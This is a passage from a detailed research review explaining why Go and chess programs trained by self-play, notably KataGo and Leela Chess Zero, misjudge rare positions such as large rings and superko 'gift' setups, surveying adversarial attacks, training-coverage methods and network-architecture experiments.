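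The same pattern appeared in three other board games: Pentago, Oware and checkers. Neumann and Gros trace it to the way games branch. Suppose a game has seven equally likely moves every turn, and no two sequences of moves lead to the same board. After one move there are 7 positions, each reached in 1/7 of games. After two there are 49, each reached in 1/49. A position ranked around 49th therefore has a frequency of around 1/49, and in general frequency falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the position's rank. In simulations, the real rules of Connect Four and Pentago smoothed out the sudden drops in frequency between one move and the next, even when the moves were random. Earlier studies had found Zipf's law in people's openings in chess and Go. So the long tail of rare positions comes mainly from the rules of the game, and a different style of play would not remove it.

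Neumann and Gros then compared the value heads' estimates with the true results from the Connect Four solver. The squared error tended to rise as positions became rarer. Larger networks had lower errors but showed the same trend. The rarer positions should have been easier, because they come later in the game and have fewer possible continuations. The solver's time to settle a position fell roughly exponentially with the position's rank by frequency, and the networks were most accurate on the positions that took the solver longest.

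The errors in rare positions cannot be due only to misleading training results from imperfect play, because the error also rose with rarity when Neumann and Gros measured it against the results of the programs' own training games. A more serious objection is that "easier" here means easier for a search. A position that a solver settles in a few steps may still be hard for a network to judge without looking ahead.

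The study tested a theory of why larger networks perform better. According to the theory, a network learns separate tasks from most to least frequent, and each takes up a fixed part of its capacity, so its error should jump at the frequency rank where the capacity runs out. In Connect Four, the error rose smoothly instead. Neumann and Gros suggest this is because positions are not independent tasks, and what a network learns about one carries over to others.

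Oware came closer to the predicted jump. Players capture seeds until few are left, so many games end in the same small set of nearly empty boards. These endings are absent from the hundred or so most common positions but make up more than 80% of those ranked just below. At that rank, the error of all but the largest networks jumped by up to a factor of ten, although a simple search can solve most of the endings. The largest networks learned the endings well but became worse at the more common opening positions and played worse overall. The largest one had learned the openings earlier in training and then lost accuracy on them. So a network can be wrong even about some of the most common positions in its training data.

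These results support a general link between rarity and error. They are weaker evidence that rarity explains KataGo's errors on rings, because Neumann and Gros ranked individual positions rather than classes of positions, and the error they measured grew gradually. KataGo is wrong about a whole class of positions with more than 99% confidence, but still plays excellently in other middle-game positions that are individually just as rare.

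### How a blind spot can confirm itself

Rarity may do more damage in self-play than in ordinary training, because the program produces its own data. For the chess games that Ruoss and colleagues used, an independent engine supplied the correct evaluation of each position. In self-play, the only evidence about a position is how the program's own games turned out. Trudeau and Bowling describe the value head's output as an estimate of the result under the program's current way of playing. If neither side ever plays the right attack, a value head can predict the results of self-play perfectly and still be wrong about who should win.

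Suppose that Black has a large ring that White could capture, but the value head rates the ring as safe. The same network chooses White's moves, so it also rates the ring as safe when playing White. It therefore evaluates an attack on the ring as a wasted turn, and the policy head gives the first move of the attack a very low probability.

The search could correct this, but it uses the same two outputs to divide its visits. It scores each move by adding a bonus, based on the policy head's probability, to the move's average value. For example, an ordinary move elsewhere might have a value of −0.1 for White, while the attacking move has a probability of 0.001 and a value of −0.5 after one visit. If the constant α in the bonus is 1, the attacking move's bonus is 0.001 × √(S − 1) / 2, where *S* is the number of visits to the current position. For the bonus to make up the 0.4 difference in value,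 *S* must reach about 640,000, whereas AlphaZero used 800 in training. Even then, the search would visit the attacking move only once more, and the capture might be dozens of moves away.

So White plays elsewhere, and Black, with no reason to defend the ring, does too. Something else decides the game, and if Black wins, the training data contain another game in which the owner of a large ring won. The value head's confident prediction then has a squared error of zero. The error of 4 in the earlier calculation occurs only when someone carries out the attack.

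If White captures the ring in 5% of such games and Black wins the rest, the average result for Black is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. A value head that outputs 0.9, or a 95% chance of winning, therefore minimizes squared error on the training data. But the true value is −1 against an opponent who always attacks correctly.

AlphaZero has two sources of randomness that might break this loop. It adds noise to the policy head's probabilities for the move about to be played, and it picks some moves at random in proportion to their visits. Trudeau and Bowling point out that random picks are limited to the start of the game, because too many would make the program learn from weak play. In their best settings for AlphaZero, only the first ten moves in Connect Four and the first two in 9-by-9 Go were picked this way. The noise applies throughout the game, but it would have to favour the right move many times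 for the program to play out a long attack. If each of ten necessary moves had a 10% chance of being played, all ten would occur once in 10 billion attempts on average.

Self-play can also break the loop by learning backwards from the capture. When a ring is one or two moves from capture, even a short search finds the capture, and the game's result then differs from the value head's estimate. As the value head learns that such positions are lost, searches that begin a few moves earlier can use its corrected estimates, and the correction can spread backwards through the game. Each stage takes many games with rings, and such games are rare. In the games of Wang and colleagues, KataGo's estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture, which suggests that the correction had not spread far.

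No experiment has followed this loop through KataGo's training, so it remains an argument about what self-play would tend to do. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) similarly named self-play as a likely remaining cause after finding that a Go program with a different network design was also vulnerable to rings. They suggest that playing only against an equally strong opponent that reasons the same way may discourage exploration and leave the program in a local equilibrium, where small changes to either side's play bring no improvement, although a very different strategy would win.

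### Why self-play should remove such errors, and where the argument fails

There is a respectable theoretical case that self-play should get rid of errors like this. It uses a measure called exploitability, which *Student of Games* (2021) defines for a pair of strategies π₁ and π₂ in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss:

exploitability = ½ × [max u₁(π₁′, π₂) + max u₂(π₁, π₂′)]

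Here u₁ and u₂ are the average payoffs to the two players. The first maximum is over every strategy π₁′ the first player could use against π₂, and the second is over every strategy π₂′ the second player could use against π₁. At a Nash equilibrium neither player can gain by changing strategy, so the exploitability is zero.

Nobody can compute the maximum for Go, but any successful opponent gives a lower bound on it, as Tseng and colleagues note. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, an adversary that wins 97.3% of its games, playing each colour equally often, has an average payoff of 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946. The highest possible exploitability is 1. By this measure KataGo at 4,096 visits is close to the worst possible player, although it beats every human professional who plays in the usual way.

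In the simplest version of the convergence argument, self-play is a series of rounds. In each round, the program finds a best response, the strategy that does best against its strategy from the previous round. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) proves that if the strategies stop changing, the final ones form a Nash equilibrium, in which each is a best response to the other and so neither can be exploited.

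But the series may never stop changing. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always plays rock learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. The same can happen in games like Go and chess, where both players see the whole board. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* gives an example and explains why. A best response only has to be correct in positions that the current opponent allows, and it can play arbitrarily badly everywhere else. Those other positions matter as soon as the opponent changes. This coverage problem occurs even when each round finds a perfect best response.

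Practical programs do not find perfect best responses. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, list several ways self-play can fall short. Learning may cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, it may settle in a local equilibrium, or the network may be unable to represent the best strategy.

Other methods have stronger guarantees. In fictitious play, each player responds to the average of the opponent's past behaviour instead of its latest version. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) describes how these averages converge to a Nash equilibrium in two-player games of this kind, even if the responses are only approximately the best. A related method, double oracle, responds to an equilibrium mixture of all the strategies found so far. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*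 (2025) contrasts both with plain self-play, which has no such guarantee. Because these methods retain old opponents, a weakness that one of them has exploited cannot return unnoticed. They still depend on finding a good response in every round, so if the learning method misses the cyclic attack, averaging over past versions of the program will not reveal it.

Shah, Somani and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Reinforcement Learning for Turn-based Zero-sum Markov Games* that training in the style of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, converges if the search improves on the current estimates, the learner generalises those improvements to the whole game, and the program explores enough to visit representative positions from all parts of the game. Ordinary self-play does not guarantee that much exploration.

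The proof also indicates how many steps full exploration might take. For a game whose positions form a continuous space with *d* dimensions, one version of the method needs about (1/ε)^(d+4) steps to reduce the error in its value estimates to ε, leaving out logarithmic factors. In the worst case, any method needs at least about (1/ε)^(d+2) steps. With ten dimensions, halving the error could therefore take at least 4,000 times as many steps. A Go board has 361 points, though its positions do not form a continuous space. Go also has regularities that a network can use to do far better than the worst case, which is how KataGo became so strong after visiting a tiny fraction of all positions. But these regularities may not hold for a ring, in which case they would not help there.

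It may seem that a program could manage with good coverage of good play. Cui and Du show with a tiny game that this is not enough. One player chooses a row and wants a high number, and the other chooses a column and wants a low one. The data contain plenty of examples of three of the four outcomes:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Row 2 | never observed | 0.75 |

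The best play is row 1 and column 1 if the missing number is 0, and row 2 and column 2 if it is 1. The data include the outcome of best play in both cases, but they don't show which case is real. To be sure that a strategy is safe, a learner needs data on what happens when one player follows that strategy and the other tries anything else. Cui and Du prove that no weaker requirement on the data is enough in general, and that this also holds for turn-based games.

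The cyclic adversary departs from good play in this way. Its opening moves are poor, and two strong players would rarely reach the resulting positions. The theorem concerns a learner with a fixed set of games, whereas KataGo has the rules built in and can generate new games or search ahead. But when its search does not reach the game's outcome, it has to rely on what it learned from earlier games.

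### Widening coverage before anyone finds an exploit

If narrow coverage weakens programs trained by self-play, a program should improve when its training covers a wider range of positions, even if nobody chose those positions with an attack in mind. This test differs from seeding games with known exploit positions, which KataGo's developers tried later.

Trudeau and Bowling's method, Go-Exploit, changes where self-play games begin. It keeps an archive of positions that the program has reached in play or examined during search. Some training games start from the usual opening position and others from a random position in the archive. Each game then continues as in AlphaZero, with the first few moves chosen randomly, so the exploration that AlphaZero confines to the opening happens at all stages of the game.

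They compared four versions of Go-Exploit with AlphaZero, using 30 training runs of each. In 9-by-9 Go, the Go-Exploit programs won 75% to 80% of their games against AlphaZero a third of the way through training and 64% to 67% at the end. In Connect Four, they won 59% to 64% at the end. The Go-Exploit programs also visited more distinct positions than AlphaZero, particularly late in the game, and their value heads were more accurate. In 9-by-9 Go, their average loss on positions from complete games was 0.214 to 0.241, compared with 0.293 for AlphaZero. These test games all began from the normal starting position, as all of AlphaZero's training games had, so one might have expected AlphaZero to do better.

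Wider coverage is only one possible reason for Go-Exploit's gain. Games that start in the middle are shorter, so Go-Exploit finished about twice as many for the same amount of training. Each game gives the value head one independent result to learn from, and the extra results could account for some of the gain. Trudeau and Bowling credit both effects but did not separate them.

KataGo already varies its training games to some extent. It chooses the first few moves at random from the policy head's probabilities, and sometimes goes back to an earlier position and plays a different move. When Trudeau and Bowling added these techniques to AlphaZero in Connect Four, they helped slightly, but much less than Go-Exploit did.

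No one has tested Go-Exploit against an adversary trained to beat it, so its effect on exploitability is unknown. Its archive can hold only positions that the program has played or searched. Go-Exploit would return more often to a ring that had arisen by chance, but few rings will enter the archive if the network and the search both rarely lead to them.

Ruoss and colleagues isolated the effect of frequency more cleanly, although they were only trying to choose a training method. They trained a small network on positions from a million human chess games, with duplicates removed so that each position was equally likely to be selected. They trained an identical network on the same positions at their natural frequencies, so common openings came up much more often. The network trained with uniform sampling solved 83.3% of a set of chess puzzles, compared with 49.9% for the other network. On positions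 from new games, it found the best move 63.0% of the time, compared with 48.2%.

The engine Stockfish evaluated every position, so neither network could fall into the self-confirming loop. The difference came from how often each position appeared. Part of it is unsurprising, because the test positions from new games also had no duplicates and so resembled the uniform training set. But the gap was larger on the puzzles, which came from a separate collection. Ruoss and colleagues attribute it to the greater variety of positions under uniform sampling. However, uniform sampling doesn't add new kinds of positions, and a class that makes up one in 10,000 distinct positions still makes up only about one in 10,000 training examples.

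Czempin and Gleave varied the opponents instead of the positions. They trained one agent, the protagonist, against a population of opponents that differed only in their random starting parameters. They then tested the protagonist by freezing it and training new adversaries against it, as Wang and colleagues later did with KataGo. They used two games, both simple compared with Go.

In Laser Tag, two agents move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. Agents trained by self-play for 25 million time steps lost, on average, to adversaries trained for fewer than 15 million. Adversaries needed almost twice as long against an agent trained with 80 opponents, but they did eventually beat such agents on average. This defence also required a lot of computation, because each of the 80 opponents trained for as long as the agent being defended. The self-play agents varied greatly, and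 some resisted attack without any special training.

In the other game, Simple Push, one agent knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and the other has to work it out from the first agent's movements. No attack succeeded in the original game. Czempin and Gleave then let each agent send the other signals that had no effect on the game or the score, which a perfect player would ignore. Adversaries could exploit agents trained by self-play when there were 50 possible signals, but failed when there were fewer than 25. As in the image attacks, irrelevant inputs caused the failure, and having more of them made an attack easier. Yet training against just two opponents removed most of the weakness. New adversaries then did about as well as the protagonist's training opponents had, and using more than two opponents brought no clear further benefit.

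Czempin and Gleave suspect that the number of opponents needed depends on how many broad strategies a game allows, rather than directly on how many positions it has. If so, training against a population of opponents might be feasible even for Go. But opponents that differ only in their random starting parameters could all share the same blind spot, and then none would learn to attack it. Tseng and colleagues suggest trying more elaborate population methods on Go, as well as DeepNash, a method that approximates a Nash equilibrium and has been scaled to the board game Stratego. They hope such training would discover strategies like the cyclic attack and remove the weakness before an outside adversary finds it.

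## Learning a rule that works almost everywhere and fails in special cases

Undertraining may explain why self-play didn't correct KataGo's judgement of large rings, but it doesn't explain what the network computes when it gets one wrong. In game after game, KataGo puts the ring owner's chance of winning above 99%, where one might expect uncertain and inconsistent estimates if the network had simply had too little practice with rings. David Wu, KataGo's author, thinks the network learned a specific method of judging groups that goes wrong on rings.

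### When a rule counts as misgeneralised

Write y(s) for the true result of a position *s* under best play, and r(s) for the result that some rule gives. The rule is misgeneralised on a class of positions *C* if

P(r(s) = y(s)) ≈ 1 over all positions in the training games

P(r(s) = y(s)) is low over positions in *C*

and if one can tell whether a position belongs to *C* without running the network. The last condition is needed because every network that makes mistakes is wrong on some set of positions, namely the ones it gets wrong. "Positions with a large ring that has no other way to live" is a class that a Go player can recognise on the board.

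Gradient descent would correct a misgeneralised rule if the positions where the rule fails were common in training, so this explanation also requires some undertraining. But it makes a stronger prediction than undertraining alone, because anyone who knows the rule can work out in advance which positions the network will misjudge, and in whose favour.

### Counting liberties by passing totals along

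Wu's proposal starts from how KataGo's network moves information across the board. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked is convolutional, so each layer computes new numbers for a point from the previous layer's numbers at that point and its immediate neighbours. Information about a stone therefore travels one point per layer. Each layer also has its own parameters, so training by gradient descent has to fit each step separately.

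A large group's safety depends on its total number of liberties, which may lie at opposite ends of the board. Wu, who posts on the forum LessWrong as polytope, suggested that the network keeps running totals and passes them along the connected stones in every direction. For example, if a total of three liberties reaches a stone from the east, and the stone has one liberty of its own to the north, the network would pass a total of four to the stone's west neighbour. Another total would travel from west to east.

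This works if the group is shaped like a tree, which may branch but never rejoins itself. Only one path then connects any two stones, so each liberty reaches each stone once. A stone's total stops growing once the counts from the tips of all the branches have reached it. An empty point that touches two of the stones could still be counted twice, but those stones are close enough together for a layer or two to correct this.

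In an example much simpler than anything a real network does, twelve stones form a ring, and each has one liberty that it shares with no other stone. At every step, each stone takes the total its anticlockwise neighbour held one step earlier and adds its own liberty. After 12 steps every stone's total is 12, which is correct, but after 24 steps it is 24, because a ring has no end where the counting stops. If the stones stood in a row, the last one's total would be 12 after 12 steps and still 12 after 24, because the first stone has no neighbour behind it to add more.

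The network can't avoid this by always stopping after 12 steps, because it would then undercount a longer group. If totals travel both ways around the ring, the count goes wrong even sooner. After six steps in each direction, each stone has a count of 13, because the liberty of the stone directly opposite has arrived from both sides.

According to Wu, the network has no trouble with small rings because a few layers can take in the whole ring of stones around a one-point eye, and such shapes are extremely common in the training games. To handle large rings as well, the network would have to track which stones its totals already included. That would use more of its capacity and be harder to learn, and it would help in very few games.

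Wu had earlier given a plainer version on another forum, under the name lightvector, in *Ars Technica article about go*. He described a walk that starts anywhere on the group and continues in every direction until it reaches the ends, counting eyes as well as liberties. If the group forms a ring, the walk never ends and counts the same eye two or three times, so a group with one eye can be counted as having two.

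He also pointed out that the faulty method often gives the right answer on rings by chance. A false eye is an empty point whose surrounding stones the opponent can separate and capture piece by piece. In a ring, those stones may also be connected through the rest of the ring, so some rings live with eyes that would be false in any other group. Go players call such a group a two-headed dragon. As a result, even the few training games with large rings don't all provide evidence against the method.

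Two features of KataGo complicate this account. Its input marks groups with one, two or three liberties, so the network doesn't have to count those itself, but a large ring usually has more than three until shortly before its capture. Some layers also pool information from the whole board, so information doesn't travel only between neighbouring points, but the pooled summary doesn't show which stones are connected to which.

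### Breaking the ring

The LessWrong essay that prompted Wu's comment argued that miscounted liberties couldn't fully explain the failure, because KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties on its inside. Wu thought this supported his view, because if the network handles interior liberties when there is no large ring and fails when there is one, the ring must be causing the failure.

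Wu had tested this by editing positions that KataGo misjudged. He broke the ring with a crosscut, in which two black and two white stones fill a two-by-two square, with each colour on one diagonal. Neither colour connects through it, so the surrounding group no longer closes on itself, but the group inside still can't get out. Removing one of the ring's stones would also have broken it, but might have let the group inside escape, and then the position would have differed in two ways.

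Breaking the ring in this way removed the misjudgement. Wu found this consistently across many positions, whether most of the ring's liberties lay outside it or were shared with the group inside. He also manually tested three other convolutional Go programs, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and MiniGo, and all three badly misjudged rings too.

Wu attributes the blind spots to the combination of a convolutional network and scarce data, so his explanation includes undertraining. He said he was more than 70% confident that it was right in outline, even if some details were wrong.

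The edits are good evidence that the closed ring triggers the error. They fit poorly with the standard picture of an adversarial example, in which the decisive change looks like noise. A Go player can describe this change, and it works on many positions. The edits are weaker evidence that the counting method causes the error. Breaking a ring also turns a rare kind of position into a common one, so undertraining would also explain the improvement. A network that treated a ring like any other large group would overrate it too, because large groups usually live.

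The counting explanation makes a more specific prediction that could separate the two. If the network multiplies the count, its evaluation should flip at some particular ratio of liberties as an experimenter adds or fills them. For example, a ring with five liberties might be in a capturing race against a group with twelve. Counting the ring's liberties twice gives 10, too few to win the race, while counting them three times gives 15, which is enough. Wu's published drawing of three typical cases shows where the error occurs but can't test this numerical prediction.

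### Two boards that differ by one stone

To look for the error inside the network, Wang and colleagues took a position with a ring and changed one stone so that the ring no longer closed. They then ran the network on both boards and compared its activations layer by layer. In a convolutional network, each layer's activations form a stack of maps called channels, each with one number for every point on the board.

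The two boards produced fairly similar activations at layer 25 but strongly different ones at layer 26, where the differences were concentrated in a few channels. Wang and colleagues found no comparable trend in earlier layers.

They then gave the same closed ring position to the network they had attacked and to a later version of KataGo that had trained on ring positions. Training on rings had changed the activations at the same channels as breaking the ring did, and in a similar pattern. Those channels therefore probably have something to do with the error.

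A difference in activations doesn't show that the channels count liberties. They might hold a liberty total, an estimate of whether the group is alive, or some other quantity that depends on one of these. The difference also doesn't prove that the channels cause the misjudgement. To test that, someone would have to replace the channels' values on the ring position with values from the broken ring and see whether the value head's estimate changes to match.

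The sudden divergence also doesn't quite fit Wu's account. If a total grows with every lap of the ring, one might expect the two boards to diverge gradually over many layers. They may do so too faintly to stand out, with the network converting its totals into a judgement of the group at layer 26, but the comparison can't show whether this happens.

### Replacing the convolutions

If convolutions cause the problem, a network without them might not have it. The main alternative is the transformer, in which each point on the board can receive information from every other point within a single layer, through a step called attention. For each point, attention calculates a weight for every other point and combines their numbers according to those weights. Wu said he had no idea whether a transformer would do better on rings.

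Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional layers with a 16-layer vision transformer, a design first developed for images, and trained it from scratch on games it played against itself. This matters because a network trained on KataGo's games could have picked up KataGo's misjudgements along with its skill.

The test is informative only if the new program is strong. Tseng and colleagues estimate that it plays at the level of the best professionals with 32,768 visits. *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, reports that it beat the 7-dan professional Yilun Yang and split two games with the 4-dan professional Ryan Li. The loss to Li began with the "flying dagger", a complicated corner sequence that was a known weakness of earlier Go programs. KataGo had trained on the sequence from hand-made positions, but the transformer had not. So self-play left the transformer with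 a second weakness found in earlier programs, despite its different design.

The transformer was also vulnerable to ring attacks. The adversary that Wang and colleagues had trained against KataGo won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, with no further training. After Tseng and colleagues trained the adversary further against the transformer, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Kellin Pelrine also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits with his own ring attack.

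In one of its wins, the adversary began claiming the centre at move 17 and had a group there by move 49. The transformer surrounded this group, which served as bait, closing the ring at move 248 and capturing the group at move 255. The adversary then played back into the empty space and built a new group inside the ring. By move 283 the ring could no longer be saved, and the adversary captured it at move 335.

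The experiment by Tseng and colleagues shows that a program can have the weakness without convolutions. They conclude that convolutions are not the cause, but KataGo's own error might still arise from passing totals between neighbours, while the transformer makes a similar error for a different reason.

It might even be the same route. Attention lets the network combine information from opposite sides of the board, but the network still has to work out which stones belong to the same group, and it could do that by following a chain of neighbours. Distance alone seems unlikely to explain the errors, since the transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11, where all the points are close together.

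The transformer also trained for only 563 V100 GPU-days, about 3.5% of the computation used to train the attacked KataGo network, and it was weaker than a convolutional program given the same computation per move. Tseng and colleagues therefore leave open whether a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would judge rings correctly.

### Mixing the two designs

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, got a more encouraging result by combining convolutional blocks, which are good at local shapes, with transformer blocks, which can connect distant parts of the board. They first tried various arrangements on 9-by-9 Go. Against four KataGo networks, a purely convolutional program won 54.6% of its games and a pure transformer won 39.9%. The best mixture, two convolutional blocks followed by one transformer block, with that sequence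 repeated once, won 60.8%.

For the full-sized board, they trained a hybrid and a purely convolutional network, each with ten blocks, on the same million games between strong human players. They then tested both on 24 games between the cyclic adversary and KataGo, checking whether each network could predict who would own the stones in the ring at the end. Outputs ranged from −1 for White to +1 for Black, and the average squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the hybrid.

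A network that always answered 0, expressing no opinion, would have an error of 1. The convolutional network's error was much higher, so it was confidently wrong on average, as KataGo is. The hybrid did much better than the convolutional network but still no better than always answering 0, presumably because it was right about some rings and badly wrong about others.

Each network also continued the same 24 games against the adversary, playing 30 times from each starting position. The rings were already on the board, so the network had to recognise the danger and respond correctly. The adversary's attack succeeded 70.44% of the time against the convolutional network and 23.91% against the hybrid.

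Both networks learned from the same games, so a shortage of rings in the data can't explain the difference between them, and the design of the network must matter. But the adversary had trained only against KataGo, not against the hybrid. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also lost only 2.5% of its games to an adversary that had not trained against it, but it lost most of its games after the adversary did.

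The comparison doesn't directly test Wu's counting method either. Each convolutional block contains two layers, so information in a ten-block network can travel only about 20 points, barely the width of the board. The path halfway round a large ring may be longer than that. The hybrid may have done better simply because its transformer blocks let distant stones influence one another. KataGo's attacked network has 40 blocks, so limited range is a less likely explanation for its errors.

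Ju and colleagues found a similar gap on ladders. A ladder is a zigzag chase across the board, and whether the fleeing stones escape often depends on a single stone far away. To see what each network had learned, they froze it and trained only a small added output to predict the result. The prediction was right for 59.15% of ladders with the convolutional network and 80.01% with the hybrid. The researchers collected more than 1.6 million ladders from human games, so a convolutional network can have trouble with a long pattern even when examples are plentiful.

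Ju and colleagues' convolutional network misjudged rings as KataGo does, though it had learned from human games and never played against itself. They don't draw attention to this result, but it shows that the error doesn't require self-play, in which a network can reinforce its own mistakes. Scarce examples and a convolutional design seem to be enough, at least in a small network that is far weaker than KataGo.

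### KataGo's own transformers

KataGo itself has now changed its design, releasing its first official version with transformer support on 29 July 2026. Its training site describes the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all the earlier ones. On 25 August the project uploaded the first transformers to its main training run and announced that self-play would switch to them shortly. By 15 September training was going well, but the developers suspected that a problem with it was still holding the transformers back.

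These networks could provide a much stronger test than the small transformer of Tseng and colleagues, but the site's updates don't mention any trials against cyclic attacks, and none seem to have appeared elsewhere. A good result would also be hard to interpret, because KataGo's developers have been adding ring positions to its training games since December 2022. A transformer might handle rings well because of this extra training rather than its design. To isolate the effect of the design, someone would have to train a convolutional network and a transformer on the same games, then train a new adversary against each.

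### The gift attack

KataGo also has a blind spot that doesn't involve rings. Tseng and colleagues found it when they attacked a version from December 2023 that had already trained on ring positions. They started from an early snapshot of the cyclic adversary, before it had settled on rings, and trained it with 6% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 91% of its games against KataGo at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones for nothing.

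The trick depends on superko, the rule against recreating an earlier position of the whole board. Suppose KataGo has White and a single white stone stands beside an empty point. The attack goes as follows:

1. White plays on the empty point, which makes a pair of stones with one liberty left.
2. Black fills that liberty and captures the pair.
3. White would now like to play where the original stone stood, and so capture the stone that Black has just placed.

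The third move would leave the board exactly as it was before White's gift, so one version of the rule, positional superko, forbids it. Another version, situational superko, forbids a repetition only if it is also the same player's turn. It was White's turn before the gift and would be Black's turn after the recapture, so situational superko allows the move.

The adversary sets up positions in which the forbidden recapture decides whether a group lives. *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, describes a game in which KataGo's estimate of its winning chances had reached 98% by move 24. KataGo first offered two stones at move 206, when this did no harm. At move 263 the adversary made one eye for a dead group at the top of the board. KataGo offered two more stones there at move 344, the adversary took them, and superko prevented KataGo from recapturing. The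 adversary then made a second eye, which brought the group to life. The same thing happened on the left side at move 366, and KataGo lost by 10.5 points.

KataGo's network receives the superko rule as part of its input, along with a marker for moves that superko forbids. But when KataGo is about to give up the stones, the recapture is still two moves away and not yet forbidden, so the network has to predict without the marker's help that superko will forbid it.

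The network has probably learned to ignore which version of superko is in force, because the version almost never affects the best move or who is winning. In the positions that the gift adversary sets up, the network's predictions stay the same when the superko setting changes. Similar shapes come up fairly often in ordinary games, but there the moves come in a different order and the recapture is legal. A rule like "this shape is harmless, whatever the superko setting" would therefore be right nearly every time but wrong in the gift adversary's positions.

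The shape in this example is reasonably common, but self-play rarely produces it together with a relevant superko ban and a group whose life depends on the ban. One can call this undertraining on the combination, but the network's experience of the shape in other circumstances makes the problem worse, because it teaches the network the wrong answer.

Overgeneralisation explains why KataGo doesn't recognise the gift as dangerous, but it doesn't fully explain why KataGo makes the gift at all, since Tseng and colleagues point out that giving up the stones would bring no benefit even without superko. Pelrine's attempts to copy the attack suggest that timing matters. He succeeded when KataGo used one visit, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo never offered the stones, even though he had set up the right shapes. According to the website, the attacker may also need to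 balance the value of moves elsewhere on the board, so that KataGo rates no other move much higher.

More search defeats the gift attack more easily than the cyclic attack. The mistake in the gift attack takes only two or three moves, so a modest search can reach the forbidden recapture. In the cyclic attack, the capture of the ring may be dozens of moves away.

### Chess solutions that the network finds and then drops

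In Go, the evidence for misgeneralised rules comes mainly from a network's inputs and outputs. In chess, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) looked inside a network and found a case where one learned tendency overrides a correct calculation. Their paper, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studies the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program trained by self-play. The network is a 15-layer transformer, and they examined it mostly without search.

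Sandmann and colleagues applied the policy head to the activations of each layer in turn, as if the network ended there, to see which move it would have chosen. They used puzzles with one clearly best line of play. In many cases, a middle layer ranked the right move first, but the final output ranked another move higher. They call these forgotten puzzles. They collected 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved and that met the same main selection criteria.

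The middle layers might have picked the right move by luck, because they play far worse than the full network. Even the second-to-last layer was rated about 600 points lower. So Sandmann and colleagues checked whether the network was calculating ahead. Earlier work on solved puzzles had found a connection in the network that carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. In 61.6% of forgotten puzzles, cutting this single connection affected the right move more than cutting the other 4,095 connections in the same component. The network was evidently working out the continuation but not playing it.

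In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead. Later layers tended to favour moves that kept the player's own king safe and avoided the opponent's threats. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations at layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

This intervention is stronger evidence of a cause than the comparison at layer 26 in KataGo, but it is blunt. With the shift, the network solved 519 more puzzles from a general set of 10,000 but failed 129 that it had previously solved. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the shift does more than recover solutions the network had already found. Sacrifices are common in puzzles, so a network that sacrifices more readily would do better on them for that reason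 alone.

The training target doesn't explain why the policy head favors the quiet move. The policy head is trained to imitate the search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran the search with its original training settings on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average. The network would therefore have been trained toward the right move if these positions had come up in training, but they probably never did.

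A lack of examples and a misgeneralised rule combine here, as in Wu's account of the rings. The network has a method that finds the answer, but it also tends to choose safe moves, which is sensible in most games, and it has trained too little on positions where the two conflict. Whether some layer of KataGo also represents the danger to a ring is an open question. One way to start investigating it would be to apply the value head to KataGo's middle layers in the same way.

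### What each explanation predicts

The explanations overlap, so the table shows what to expect if each were the main cause of a blind spot. Undertraining and a misgeneralised rule are hardest to tell apart by search, because under either one the value head may be wrong about every position the search reaches until the capture. Their predictions differ most when the network is retrained on a few kinds of ring and then tested on others.

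| Test | Adversarial examples | Undertraining | Misgeneralised rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited boards | Small changes with no evident meaning cause errors, even close to ordinary positions | Errors grow as positions become less like those in the training games | The error comes and goes with one nameable property, such as whether the ring closes |
| Retraining | Attacked examples protect against similar attacks; more ordinary games help little | Accuracy improves steadily on each kind of position that the new games cover | Little lasting gain until the network learns a better rule, then improvement on the whole class, including new variants |
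| Architecture | Most designs are vulnerable, though the particular changes that fool them may differ | Designs trained on the same games have similar gaps | Designs that make the correct rule easier to learn have fewer errors |
| Search | Averaging over many positions cancels some errors | Search helps once it reaches familiar positions or the outcome | Search helps once it reaches positions where the rule works or the outcome |
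| Transfer | Attacks carry over in part, mainly between networks that use the same fragile patterns | Attacks carry over to programs whose games lack the same positions | Attacks carry over to programs that learned the same rule, and people can learn to use them |

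## Whether small changes fool game networks as they fool image classifiers

If game networks fail the way image classifiers do, small, meaningless changes should cause errors even in ordinary positions. This is harder to test with games than with images, because a board has no obvious equivalent of a change too small to see.

### What "small" means on a board

An attacker can alter every pixel of a photograph by an amount nobody would notice, but the smallest change to a Go board is a whole stone. A 19-by-19 board has 361 points, so there are at most 722 ways to add one stone of either colour, and at most 361 × 360 = 129,960 ways to add one black stone and one white. An attacker can't follow a gradient to choose among these, since there is nothing between an empty point and a stone, but a computer can try them all.

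The bigger difficulty is showing that a small change hasn't altered the right answer, since one added stone can give a group its second eye or take its last liberty. Nobody can calculate the true result of most positions on a full-sized Go board, and people judge them less accurately than the programs do.

### Adding stones that should not matter

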